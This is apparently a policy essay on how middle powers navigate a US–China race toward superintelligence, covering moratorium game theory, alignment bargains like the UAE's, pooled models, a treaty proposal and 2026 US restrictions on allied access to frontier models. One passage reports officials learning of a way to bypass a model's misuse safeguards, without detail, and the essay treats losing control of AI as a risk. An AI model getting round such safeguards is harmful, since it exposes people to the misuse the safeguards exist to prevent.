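50(1 − p) − 100p

to each of them, so both do better to stop when p is above about 7 per cent. But a superpower that secretly carried on after its rival had stopped would be sure to finish first. Cheating would be worth 100(1 − p) − 100p, which is more than 40 until p reaches 30 per cent. Between 7 and 30 per cent, both superpowers want a moratorium and both are tempted to break it, so they would need inspections. Above 30 per cent, neither would gain by cheating.

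Tegmark treats loss of control as the default outcome, which implies a probability well above 30 per cent. A government that put the risk at 2 per cent would want to race, and no amount of inspection would change that.

Tegmark instead proposes "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals, such as developing medicines or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards for it, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft, and AGI would not be allowed until developers could give numerical guarantees of its safety. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to ASI.

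These arguments count heavily against building bigger models as fast as possible, but less heavily against forming a coalition, whose members could share chips, defend one another and still hold back the most dangerous systems. In his 2026 essay, Amodei partly supports this approach. He wants independent testers to examine frontier models and governments to have the power to block unsafe ones, but his rules would not bind China. Tegmark's plan would still leave weaker countries subject to the superpowers, because he expects the United States and China to strong-arm the rest of the world into adopting similar standards.

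### Sharing benefits in return for safety rules

A coalition could also offer benefits to other countries that accept limits on dangerous AI. In the race example, suppose an agreement gives each superpower that keeps to it shared medicines, technology and trade worth 20. Stopping is then worth 60 instead of 40, and a superpower no longer gains by cheating once the risk of losing control is above 20 per cent. The superpowers would need to trust each other less, and the agreement could work with weaker inspections.

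Amodei compares his offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 tied such help to safety commitments. States without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections in return for recognition of their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Civilian technology can also be used for weapons, as when India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

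AI makes the same difficulty more acute. If the leader hands over chips and models, a country can keep using them after breaking the rules. If the leader instead offers access over the internet, it can cut off a country that cheats, but it can also cut off one that has done nothing wrong. Internet access is therefore the better arrangement for enforcing safety rules, but it leaves the client more dependent. An international body that controlled access could reduce this problem, if the leader agreed to give up its power to cut countries off.

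Most middle powers also have little to offer in this bargain. Unlike China, Chile has no frontier AI programme that it could agree to halt in exchange for compensation. A middle power would have to offer something else, such as policing chip smuggling, admitting inspectors to its data centres or refusing to host developers trying to escape the rules.

### The Vassal's Wager

Without such an agreement, a middle power may pick a superpower and hope that it will keep them safe. Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, call this the Vassal's Wager and think it is a bad bet. They argue that middle powers can neither compete in a race to ASI nor deter the superpowers from racing, so a client is safe only if its protector reaches ASI first, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war, and then respects the client's sovereignty although nothing forces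 it to.

All four things have to happen, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that the protector has a 60 per cent chance of winning the race. If it wins, it has a 70 per cent chance of keeping control. If it does both, it has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a major war, and if it manages all three, a 50 per cent chance of respecting the client. The client's chance of coming through with its sovereignty is

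0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.168,

or about 17 per cent. Each step looks at least even, and the whole still fails five times in six.

But the alternatives may be no better than 17 per cent. Suppose that a neutral country has a 30 per cent chance that the winner, whoever it is, will respect its sovereignty. It doesn't have to guess the winner, but it still needs somebody to keep control and avoid a war. Its chance of staying sovereign is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3, or also about 17 per cent. The client might also be spared if the rival superpower wins. If that would happen in one out of ten rival victories, the client's total chance rises to about 19 per cent, slightly better than if it had stayed neutral.

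The risks of war and of losing control are strong reasons to want the race stopped. But because they reduce both countries' chances by the same proportion, they do not help a country decide whether to pick a side, unless picking a side changes those risks.

The calculation also assumes that a country either keeps its sovereignty or loses it entirely, but a protector could do anything from dictating its clients' chip imports to annexing those countries. A government that would accept the milder outcome would put its chances of a tolerable result above 17 per cent.

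### Can middle powers compete or deter?

Amadori, Alfour and colleagues allow for some exceptions to their claim that middle powers are powerless. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply the AI industry with inputs that are hard to replace, and could delay a superpower's programme by withholding them. But Amadori and colleagues argue that the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains in a handful of years.

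This answer is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, which focuses on rapid progress. If the race lasts three years and building a new supply chain takes five, the chipmaking countries have leverage for the whole race. If the race lasts fifteen years, they will lose their leverage before it ends, but their governments will have had much more time to organise. The claim is most convincing for the majority of countries, which make nothing essential.

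Nuclear weapons are the other exception. Amadori, Alfour and colleagues doubt that these weapons would deter AI development, because a government could not say exactly what research would trigger a strike and could threaten only a catastrophic response. That seems right, but a country that could not stop an American company from training a model might still be able to deter an invasion with nuclear weapons.

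Small Wars Journal (2026) describes three ways in which middle powers can resist coercion. A country can be hard to conquer quickly, tie its independence to alliances and institutions, or make others depend on it economically. In this account, military strength is the foundation, but it lasts only when a country adds at least one of the other two. Finland, which has strong defences and close ties to its partners, is one of the successful cases. A state that bets on one superpower assumes that AI will overwhelm all three protections. That could happen if the leader's systems disabled Finland's defences and made its partners unnecessary, but a smaller lead might leave the protections largely intact.

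### Does the best AI decide everything?

The four conditions rest on a strong assumption about technology. Amadori, Alfour and colleagues suppose that once AI systems do most AI research, every important military capability will depend on a single factor, how good a country's best AI is at improving AI. The country that leads on this measure then keeps widening its lead, as in the dominance doctrine.

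Some analysts think having the best model matters much less than this bet assumes. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (Wired-Gov, 2026) argues that in manufacturing, health care and shipping, a country gets most of the benefit from models that are close to the best, provided it uses them widely. It makes an exception for some military uses in which milliseconds matter. That exception is important because the bet is about military power. For example, the fourth-best model may not be able to protect a power grid from an attack by the best one.

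RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a stack of capabilities that a country needs before AI adds to its power, so no single measure decides the outcome. RAND still expects the gap between great powers and middle powers to grow, possibly because a country has to be strong in many layers at once. Middle powers could therefore fall further behind even if the theory of a runaway leader is wrong.

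Amadori, Alfour and colleagues also consider what happens if progress levels off before AI can decide a war between superpowers. Foreign companies might by then have automated much of a middle power's economy, which would reduce its diplomatic leverage. But a protector would still need allies and have rivals, so a client state could seek protection elsewhere. The wager is therefore much less dangerous than in the scenario it was named for.

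The conditions about control and war are harder to judge because a client's own choices could affect them. A country that sells its protector chips and helps pay for its data centres makes victory a little more likely, but it may also help the protector pull ahead fast enough to frighten its rival into attacking. Amadori, Alfour and colleagues expect a trailing superpower to attack if it can see that it is about to lose for good. If a client's help raised the chance of victory from 60 to 65 per cent but cut the chance of avoiding war from 80 to 70 per cent, the client's chance of a good outcome would fall from 16.8 to about 15.9 per cent.

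A client could try to secure, before its protector wins, the protector's restraint afterward, for instance through Davidson's plan for exchanging help for guarantees. According to the paper, a client that failed to secure this would have no recourse.

### The bargain struck by the United Arab Emirates

Chatham House, a British research institute, is less pessimistic about choosing a side. Its paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that middle powers specialise in part of the AI supply chain, align with a superpower, share capacity with other countries, or hedge. Its example of successful alignment is the United Arab Emirates, which it calls "a valued partner, not a vassal state". It argues that Abu Dhabi used its money, energy and location to win large concessions.

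The deal began during President Trump's visit in May 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a one-gigawatt data centre as the start of a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an AI company backed by the Emirati state, would lead the work with American partners. In November the United States approved exports of advanced chips on condition that the Emirates kept them secure, under joint American and Emirati oversight. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador announced that the first of these chips had arrived, adding, "We are not hedging" (*UAE a 'great American ally', says US official as first AI chips delivered*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

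The Emirates then won better terms by helping the United States in its war with Iran. According to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* (Hindustan Times), they carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, moved the country into the group that gets the most generous treatment. The official reasons, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, included the Emirates' help in the war, their commitment to export controls and their commercial ties to the United States.

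The change let G42 and its cloud company, Core42, buy the best American chips without a licence, but only until 6 April 2027. After that, they must have become American companies or obtained new approval. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that this condition takes up 17 words of a roughly 5,000-word rule, and that export-control experts had never seen anything like it. The rule does not explain whether G42 would have to register in an American state, sell a majority of its shares or put its sensitive work under a separate American board.

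EnterpriseAM offers three explanations for the condition. Washington may want a way out if chips leak to China, something to trade when the approval comes up for renewal, or part of the company, as it has taken stakes in other strategic firms. Each would give the United States new leverage over Emirati decisions. Emirati officials had already indicated that G42 planned to become an American company with mostly American owners, so the condition may be less of an imposition than it looks.

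Under the definition used here, the Emirates are a client on some subjects, even though Chatham House is right that they got good terms. Iran threatens them, the United States helps them meet that threat, and they have accepted American authority over how they guard their chips and perhaps over who may own their leading AI company. G42 also cut its ties with China's Huawei. It is hard to tell how much of this was in exchange for protection and how much was for computing power.

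The Emirates have ways to push back. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) notes that an Abu Dhabi fund, MGX, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft and the investment firm Silver Lake, both influential in Washington, own parts of G42 and would lose money if G42 stopped receiving chips. The Emirates have also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, but they may not be able to deliver it, since that is roughly a quarter of their current national output each year. Their holdings in the AI companies are also smaller than they sound. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 lists no Gulf investor with the 5 per cent stake that would require disclosure.

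Some of the bargaining power may belong to a few individuals. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother and national-security adviser, controls G42. Shortly before Trump's second inauguration, he and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family had recently started. Democrats in Congress say this created a major conflict of interest, which the White House denies. If the deal helped the UAE win the chips, a change of US president could weaken the arrangement.

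Partners of the same superpower can get unequal terms. In 2025, Washington allowed Saudi Arabia's AI company, Humain, to buy as many chips as the UAE's G42, the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. By the autumn of 2026, G42 had a standing approval, while Humain still had a licence that officials could revoke for a particular product or user. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that the gap was partly due to the UAE's closer defence ties with Washington and easier checks on smuggling. Other governments in the region can conclude that closer alignment brings better access.

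Alignment with the United States may also have made the Gulf's data centres more attractive targets. Attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon facilities in the Emirates, and in September the company announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of its Emirati zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck another Amazon site, in Bahrain, because it helped American military intelligence. American protection still does not meet the test for a protection racket, since Iran would be dangerous to the Emirates even without the United States. But a client judging the value of protection should subtract the attacks it attracts from those it prevents.

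Becoming American would also create a problem for G42's customers. G42 sells governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", meaning computing power they can use without putting their data under a foreign state's control. American police with a warrant can demand data that American companies store anywhere in the world, so these governments would depend on a client of the United States to protect their data from foreign states, including the United States.

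### What pooled capacity could achieve

Few middle powers could copy the Emirates, which had enormous wealth to invest and cheap energy to spare. Governments that cannot get the strongest models can either align with a superpower or coordinate with each other, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026).

Chatham House defines "sovereign AI" as a country's ability to shape, develop and deploy AI in its own interest, which need not mean building everything at home. It accepts that every country will keep depending on American or Chinese technology to some degree. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings) proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries pool whatever needs scale but each controls how it uses the results. It recommends starting with AI for transport, hospitals, telecommunications and other regulated fields, where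 buyers care more about reliability and legal control than about price. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) favours small groups of countries with different strengths, which should reach agreement more easily than large groups.

Chatham House thinks such groups work best when members face the same threats, trust one another and can punish those that defect. The European Union has research programmes, shared supercomputers and a common AI law, but its members still rely overwhelmingly on American companies for cloud computing and frontier models. Governments also need to stop foreign buyers from acquiring their best companies. Britain let Google buy the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Many people saw the sale as a compliment to British research at the time, but Chatham House now considers it a major strategic loss.

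Even a country with its own data centres needs to keep a copy of its data abroad. Amazon can move its customers' work to another continent after an attack, but a state that runs its own machines often can't. Since 2019, Estonia has kept copies of its main government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian permission. Such an arrangement requires the host to store data it may not inspect, and the other state to trust the host not to look.

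### A frontier model owned by several countries

The most ambitious form of pooling would be a frontier model owned by several middle powers. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in an interview with Tom Reed that a group of allied democracies could build one for roughly $500 billion over four years. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia could afford this, since $125 billion a year is less than half of one per cent of their combined output.

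The project would probably face harder problems than funding. It would need advanced chips, and most of those come from American designers whose sales the US government can restrict. Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could threaten to withhold equipment and components in response, but they would have to accept the risk on behalf of the other members. The members would also need to recruit researchers from companies that pay extremely well, and agree on who could order military use of the system and what would happen if a member wanted to leave with a copy.

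The project would also have to catch up, which Davidson thinks would be very hard. At the growth rates in the earlier example of two developers, a project a year behind has one eighth of the leader's capability, but only about one four-thousandth once automated research has sped up progress.

A second-rate shared model could still be worth having, because it could improve its members' alternative to a protector's offer. In the earlier example, where the protector charged whatever the client could bear, a client with an alternative worth 60 instead of 20 faced half the price. Members might therefore recover the cost of the model through better terms, even if they never used it much. But the model would have to be good enough to keep hospitals, banks and power stations running after a cut-off. If it caught up with the leading models, it would also add another competitor to the race that Tegmark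 wants to stop.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The group that named the Vassal's Wager wants middle powers to refuse the bet and organise against the AI race. It later proposed a treaty that could start without either superpower. The treaty is meant to push other countries into a system of inspections like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which would halt dangerous AI development until it could proceed safely.

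Members would stop exporting AI chips and related software to outsiders, and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. If a country not subject to inspections went on to more dangerous research, all the members would together tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally cut the country off from their economies. In extreme cases, the treaty would treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and allow members to claim a right of self-defence.

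This ladder addresses the two weaknesses that the same researchers found in nuclear threats. Its red lines would be clear in advance, and most of its penalties would fall far short of war. The last step, a military strike on an American or Chinese data centre, has neither advantage and could start the kind of great-power war that the treaty is meant to prevent.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, no country would have to antagonise a superpower while the group was too weak to matter. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce around 30 per cent of world output but have less than a tenth of the world's people. To meet the population condition, they would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. The European Union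 and India alone would just meet both conditions on recent figures, but India puts development ahead of security in AI diplomacy and would probably want generous terms.

If all the middle powers had to choose together, the treaty would be a better choice than the wager as long as it had at least about a 14 per cent chance of success. This assumes that success would preserve every country's sovereignty, and that if the treaty failed, the winner of the race would respect the sovereignty of former members only one time in ten. With the same invented risks of war and lost control as before, a former member would have under a 6 per cent chance of keeping its sovereignty after a failure, compared with 19 per cent under the wager.

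A country choosing alone can stay out of the treaty, keep its protector and still benefit if the treaty works. If the treaty has a 25 per cent chance of working without it, signing is worthwhile only if its signature raises that chance to about 36 per cent, which few countries could do. The trade restrictions partly address this. They make it expensive to stay outside, which gives small countries a reason to join even if they can't change the result, and each new member makes staying outside more expensive.

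Either the United States or China could use the same method against the treaty, offering one member cheap models and threatening another with tariffs. It would only have to win over enough members to bring the group below its thresholds. The proposal acknowledges that this is a serious problem and suggests very heavy penalties for leaving. It also argues that the treaty can hold only if governments sincerely fear ASI, including ASI controlled by their own ally. A government that joined mainly for better trade terms would leave if another country offered it more.

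Timing may be the greatest difficulty. In the earlier example, two racing superpowers each see only a 2 per cent risk of losing control, and each values racing at 47 and stopping at 40. Sanctions that reduced the value of racing by more than 7 would make stopping the better choice. Once a superpower is 90 per cent sure of winning, it values racing at about 86, so the sanctions would have to reduce that value by more than 46. By then its own AI systems might be making much of what the members were refusing to sell.

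## Allied access to American frontier models in 2026

Most plans for middle powers concern AI systems that nobody has built yet, but in 2026 America's allies faced a smaller version of the same problem with existing models. The US government cut off their access to two of the strongest models in the world, restored it 18 days later, and then spent months working out who should get the next ones first. If states submit to an AI power for protection, some sign of it should have appeared that year, because the allies depended on American models and the US government could have asked for something in return.

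### Why finding flaws is a form of protection

Attackers and defenders both search programs for mistakes that would let an outsider in, whether to exploit them or repair them. A model that finds these mistakes quickly therefore helps whichever side gets it first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a water company's software has 40 serious flaws that such a model can find, and that its engineers can repair ten a week. If each flaw open to attackers for one week counts as one unit of exposure, the company's total exposure depends on when it gets the model relative to the attackers. If it gets the model three weeks before they do, only ten flaws remain when the attackers start, and the engineers repair those within a week, so its exposure is 10. If both sides get the model on the same day, the attackers can find 40 open flaws in the first week, 30 in the second, 20 in the third and ten in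 the fourth, for an exposure of 100. If the company gets the model three weeks after the attackers, its exposure is 220.

Fixing flaws often takes longer than finding them. By October 2026, two British government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential flaws, and officials were still trying to fix them faster, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

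Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a few selected defenders this kind of head start by letting them use its Mythos model to search their own systems. OpenAI has a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. Until July 2026 the two companies chose the members themselves, often including large business customers, according to a CNBC report republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

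By June, Glasswing extended well beyond the United States. Anthropic said it had given Mythos to health, communications, power and water organisations in "more than 15 countries", according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). An Axios report, republished as Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), says an expansion to 150 more organisations was still under way in July, so some foreign members may have lost access before using the model. No European bank had Mythos, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

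On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the US government up to 30 days with their most capable models before other partners received them. Developers could then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get early access, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). The scheme was voluntary, and the order expressly barred its use to create a licensing requirement.

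### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed a licensing requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a different set of laws, the export controls on civilian technology that has intelligence uses. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, but he threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

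The US directive applied to foreigners wherever they were. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it covered those living in the United States, including some of the company's own employees. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, while its other models kept working. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned other developers to consider whether they needed ways to establish their users' nationality.

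Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse. It replied that the demonstration had revealed a few minor, known flaws, and that other companies' public models could find them without a bypass. At the launch, it had warned that nobody could yet make safeguards perfect. Testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal method for unlocking the model's hacking skills.

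Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem, and officials may have known more than they told the company. But part of its argument doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. If one narrow way around the safeguards justifies recalling a model, officials would probably have to recall every frontier model, and Lutnick's letter covered only two. Anthropic was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which makes it harder to know how much the technical problem mattered.

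A foreign power company that had used Mythos could still repair the flaws it had already found, but it could no longer look for new ones. Losing the model for 18 days probably did little damage to a company with a long list of repairs to finish, and more to one that had just joined Glasswing.

### The G7 looks for an exemption

Three days after the directive, G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Around the opening dinner, delegates talked to Lutnick about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Diplomats told Reuters that these could be countries or companies. Sources told The National (2026) that exchanging innovations with trusted partners would help keep China from catching up.

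The June executive order also used the phrase "trusted partners", but its partners would receive a model before the public did. The partners discussed at the G7 would have received a model that Washington was withholding from other foreigners.

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, pressed hard for access. He was glad that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reports. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026) reports his argument that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could shut it off at any moment. Macron also discussed ways round the ban with Amodei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

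Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly drew a similar lesson. Smart AI Trends (2026) quotes him on the need to "build out and diversify" and to guarantee access to AI. The same blog wrongly describes the directive as an executive order and says the shutdown lasted only days, so the quotation should be treated with caution. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, attended the summit as a guest. The American-led agreements his government joined show its position more clearly than anything he said there.

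The summit ended without an announced exemption. Macron expected progress in the coming weeks. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and security experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

### How the controls ended

Washington first restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of American cybersecurity firms in late June, DW reports. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, that the company no longer needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, and Anthropic resumed expanding Glasswing abroad.

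In return, Anthropic agreed, among other things, to actively look for security risks and deal with them. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. His formal explanation, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, was narrower and referred to the models' "diversion risks", the export-control term for the danger that a product will reach the wrong users.

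The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* interprets the conditions as requirements for bringing the model back online, and Anthropic accepted them. The reported terms include no promise from the foreign governments whose hospitals and power companies had lost access to Mythos.

The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June directive and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). One department could therefore cut off every foreign user of a model in an afternoon. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model covered by the June directive.

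### Who decides which organisations go first

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI also limited the release of a new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. It first released the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that the company called this a short-term step and did not want it to become the normal way to release a model.

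In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House had begun to dictate which organisations got the newest models. According to Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, a White House official disputed this, saying that the government does not approve releases, that testing is voluntary, and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models.

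Both accounts could be true. Officials may have no formal power to approve a list of users, but a company that had just seen Lutnick shut down a competitor's best models would be unlikely to refuse a request. Mondaq had already suggested that the voluntary scheme might be close to compulsory in practice. That month the White House also started Gold Eagle, a programme to work with private companies to find and repair software flaws. One of CNBC's sources expected the programme to put the White House in charge of deciding who may test or use frontier models.

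Outsiders had trouble finding out how to qualify. The administration finished its framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies had read the framework, while open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to download, mostly had not seen it. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the government to publish it. Companies were still eager to join the trusted-partner programme, which The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes as possibly one of the most sought-after memberships in corporate America.

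Secret criteria could make a client more obedient than published ones. A government that knows access depends only on guarding a model against theft can meet that condition and ignore Washington's other wishes. If it doesn't know the criteria, it might drop a tax on American technology companies or soften an AI law just in case. This would still be a loss of control, but very hard to detect, because no American official would have had to ask for anything.

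### Britain's testing institute

Britain has no major AI developer of its own and has gained much of its influence in AI by testing other countries' models. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, examines frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. On 1 September, Anthropic excluded the institute from pre-release testing for the first time when it released Mythos 5.1. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

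Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, officials said they wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior official called this the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy had exceptions or American agencies had already finished testing Astra.

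On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) notes that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

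Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles for getting ministers and technology executives talking. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Britain made no public concession. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, still wanted a single set of global standards for frontier AI, although Trump had said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. The institute's testing probably helped Britain regain access. It is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests frontier models, and American companies benefit from learning about dangers in their models before release. This testing is part of what Britain contributes to its protector, so Britain's claim to access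 would weaken if American agencies could do it equally well.

### Pax Silica and the pressure to choose

While Washington was restricting models, it was also recruiting allies to Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and energy for AI. By 25 June 2026 the group had 24 members (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). The European Union joined that day (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), while the controls on Anthropic's models were still in force.

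On the same day, 35 countries signed a broader statement on AI, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. In a section on "pro-innovation regulation", the signatories supported policies that encourage investment and aimed to champion rules that help companies build and expand AI systems. They also hoped to widen access to computing power, but the United States did not promise anyone access to a frontier model.

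ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes the programme as a hub with spokes, because the United States adds separate agreements with individual members to the shared declaration. These agreements let the United States draw on each country's strengths. They also mean that members bargain one at a time, which makes it harder for them to stand together if one is treated badly.

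In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and Kazakhstan joined both it and Pax Silica. The State Department then drafted a letter that would tell the 35 countries they could not combine Pax Silica with initiatives that had conflicting expectations. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report carried by the Indian Express, quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Reuters could not establish when officials meant to send the letter or whether they would change it first.

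On 15 November, the United States signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to the text printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories agreed that they share the task of protecting both technology whose theft would give a hostile power a military, intelligence or economic advantage and infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and data networks. They also resolved to set up working groups. The text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but a footnote explains that for some participants the term means artificial intelligence.

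Pax Silica has not started a cascade of countries joining. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* counts 26 signatories in November, only two more than in June. China's organisation grew from 29 founding members to 37 over roughly the same period. Both groups require little of their members, so these numbers are weak evidence of which superpower the members expect to win.

### Was access a security measure or leverage?

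The State Department's Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, said at the June event that Washington was releasing its most advanced models carefully so that its friends and partners would not "get attacked or compromised in unintended ways".

Much of the June episode fits this explanation better than a plan to pressure allies. The directive covered every foreign country, cooperative or not. It also covered foreign engineers working in the United States, which would have been an indirect way to pressure France. Washington later withdrew the controls for all countries at once, and the conditions it is known to have set applied to Anthropic.

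But restricting access by nationality was an odd response to a method of bypassing a model's safeguards. An American criminal could have used the same method as a foreign one, while a Finnish water company would have had no reason to use it. If Fable was too dangerous to leave on sale, restricting it for everyone until Anthropic had fixed the problem would have made more sense. Officials may have used export-control law, which deals with foreigners, because it was the quickest tool available.

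Trump and his officials also spoke about AI in terms of national advantage. Trump told Axios that "we are leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe had to be very careful. When The National asked whether the directive contradicted Pax Silica, a State Department representative said that protecting critical technologies was compatible with "ensuring American technology dominance". Axios concluded that the White House now judged allies by how much they helped the United States win the AI race.

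By September, the policy was reportedly to give Americans access first. Such a policy can leave allies worse protected even if the government has a sincere security reason for it. Suppose that an American water company gets a model immediately, an identical British company gets it four weeks later, and attackers get something comparable after six weeks. If each company has the same 40 flaws and repairs ten a week, the American company finishes before the attackers start, while the British company still has 20 flaws open at that point and an exposure of 30. If the attackers instead get their model after nine weeks, both companies finish in time.

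How long attackers will take to catch up is uncertain. Five weeks after the June directive, the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 and claimed the model came close to Fable, but government tests found it well behind the best American models at hacking.

The directive most likely began as a hurried security measure and gave Washington leverage whether or not anyone had planned it. Allied governments now knew that access to the models could disappear in an afternoon, and American officials had seen those governments ask for it back. There is less evidence that officials then set out to use this leverage. Their draft letter on Pax Silica threatened countries with exclusion from the coalition, whose members share investment opportunities, but the reported passages did not mention the models.

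### Did any ally obey?

The threat was real in 2026, and American models could reduce it. There is much less evidence that any government gave up control over any of its decisions to get access to them.

The draft letter was the clearest request for obedience, because it would have told governments which international organisations they could join. Few governments seem to have complied, and Kazakhstan was still in both groups in November. Within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to talks with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of working with China on AI in health care and manufacturing. The Standard points out that Pax Silica is a non-binding political declaration.

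The European Union was similarly firm about its laws. On 1 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU was looking forward to further talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos, but that its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The June statement's support for "pro-innovation regulation" would count as submission only if the EU or another signatory gave up a rule it would otherwise have kept, since a government might also relax its rules because it thought they were bad for growth.

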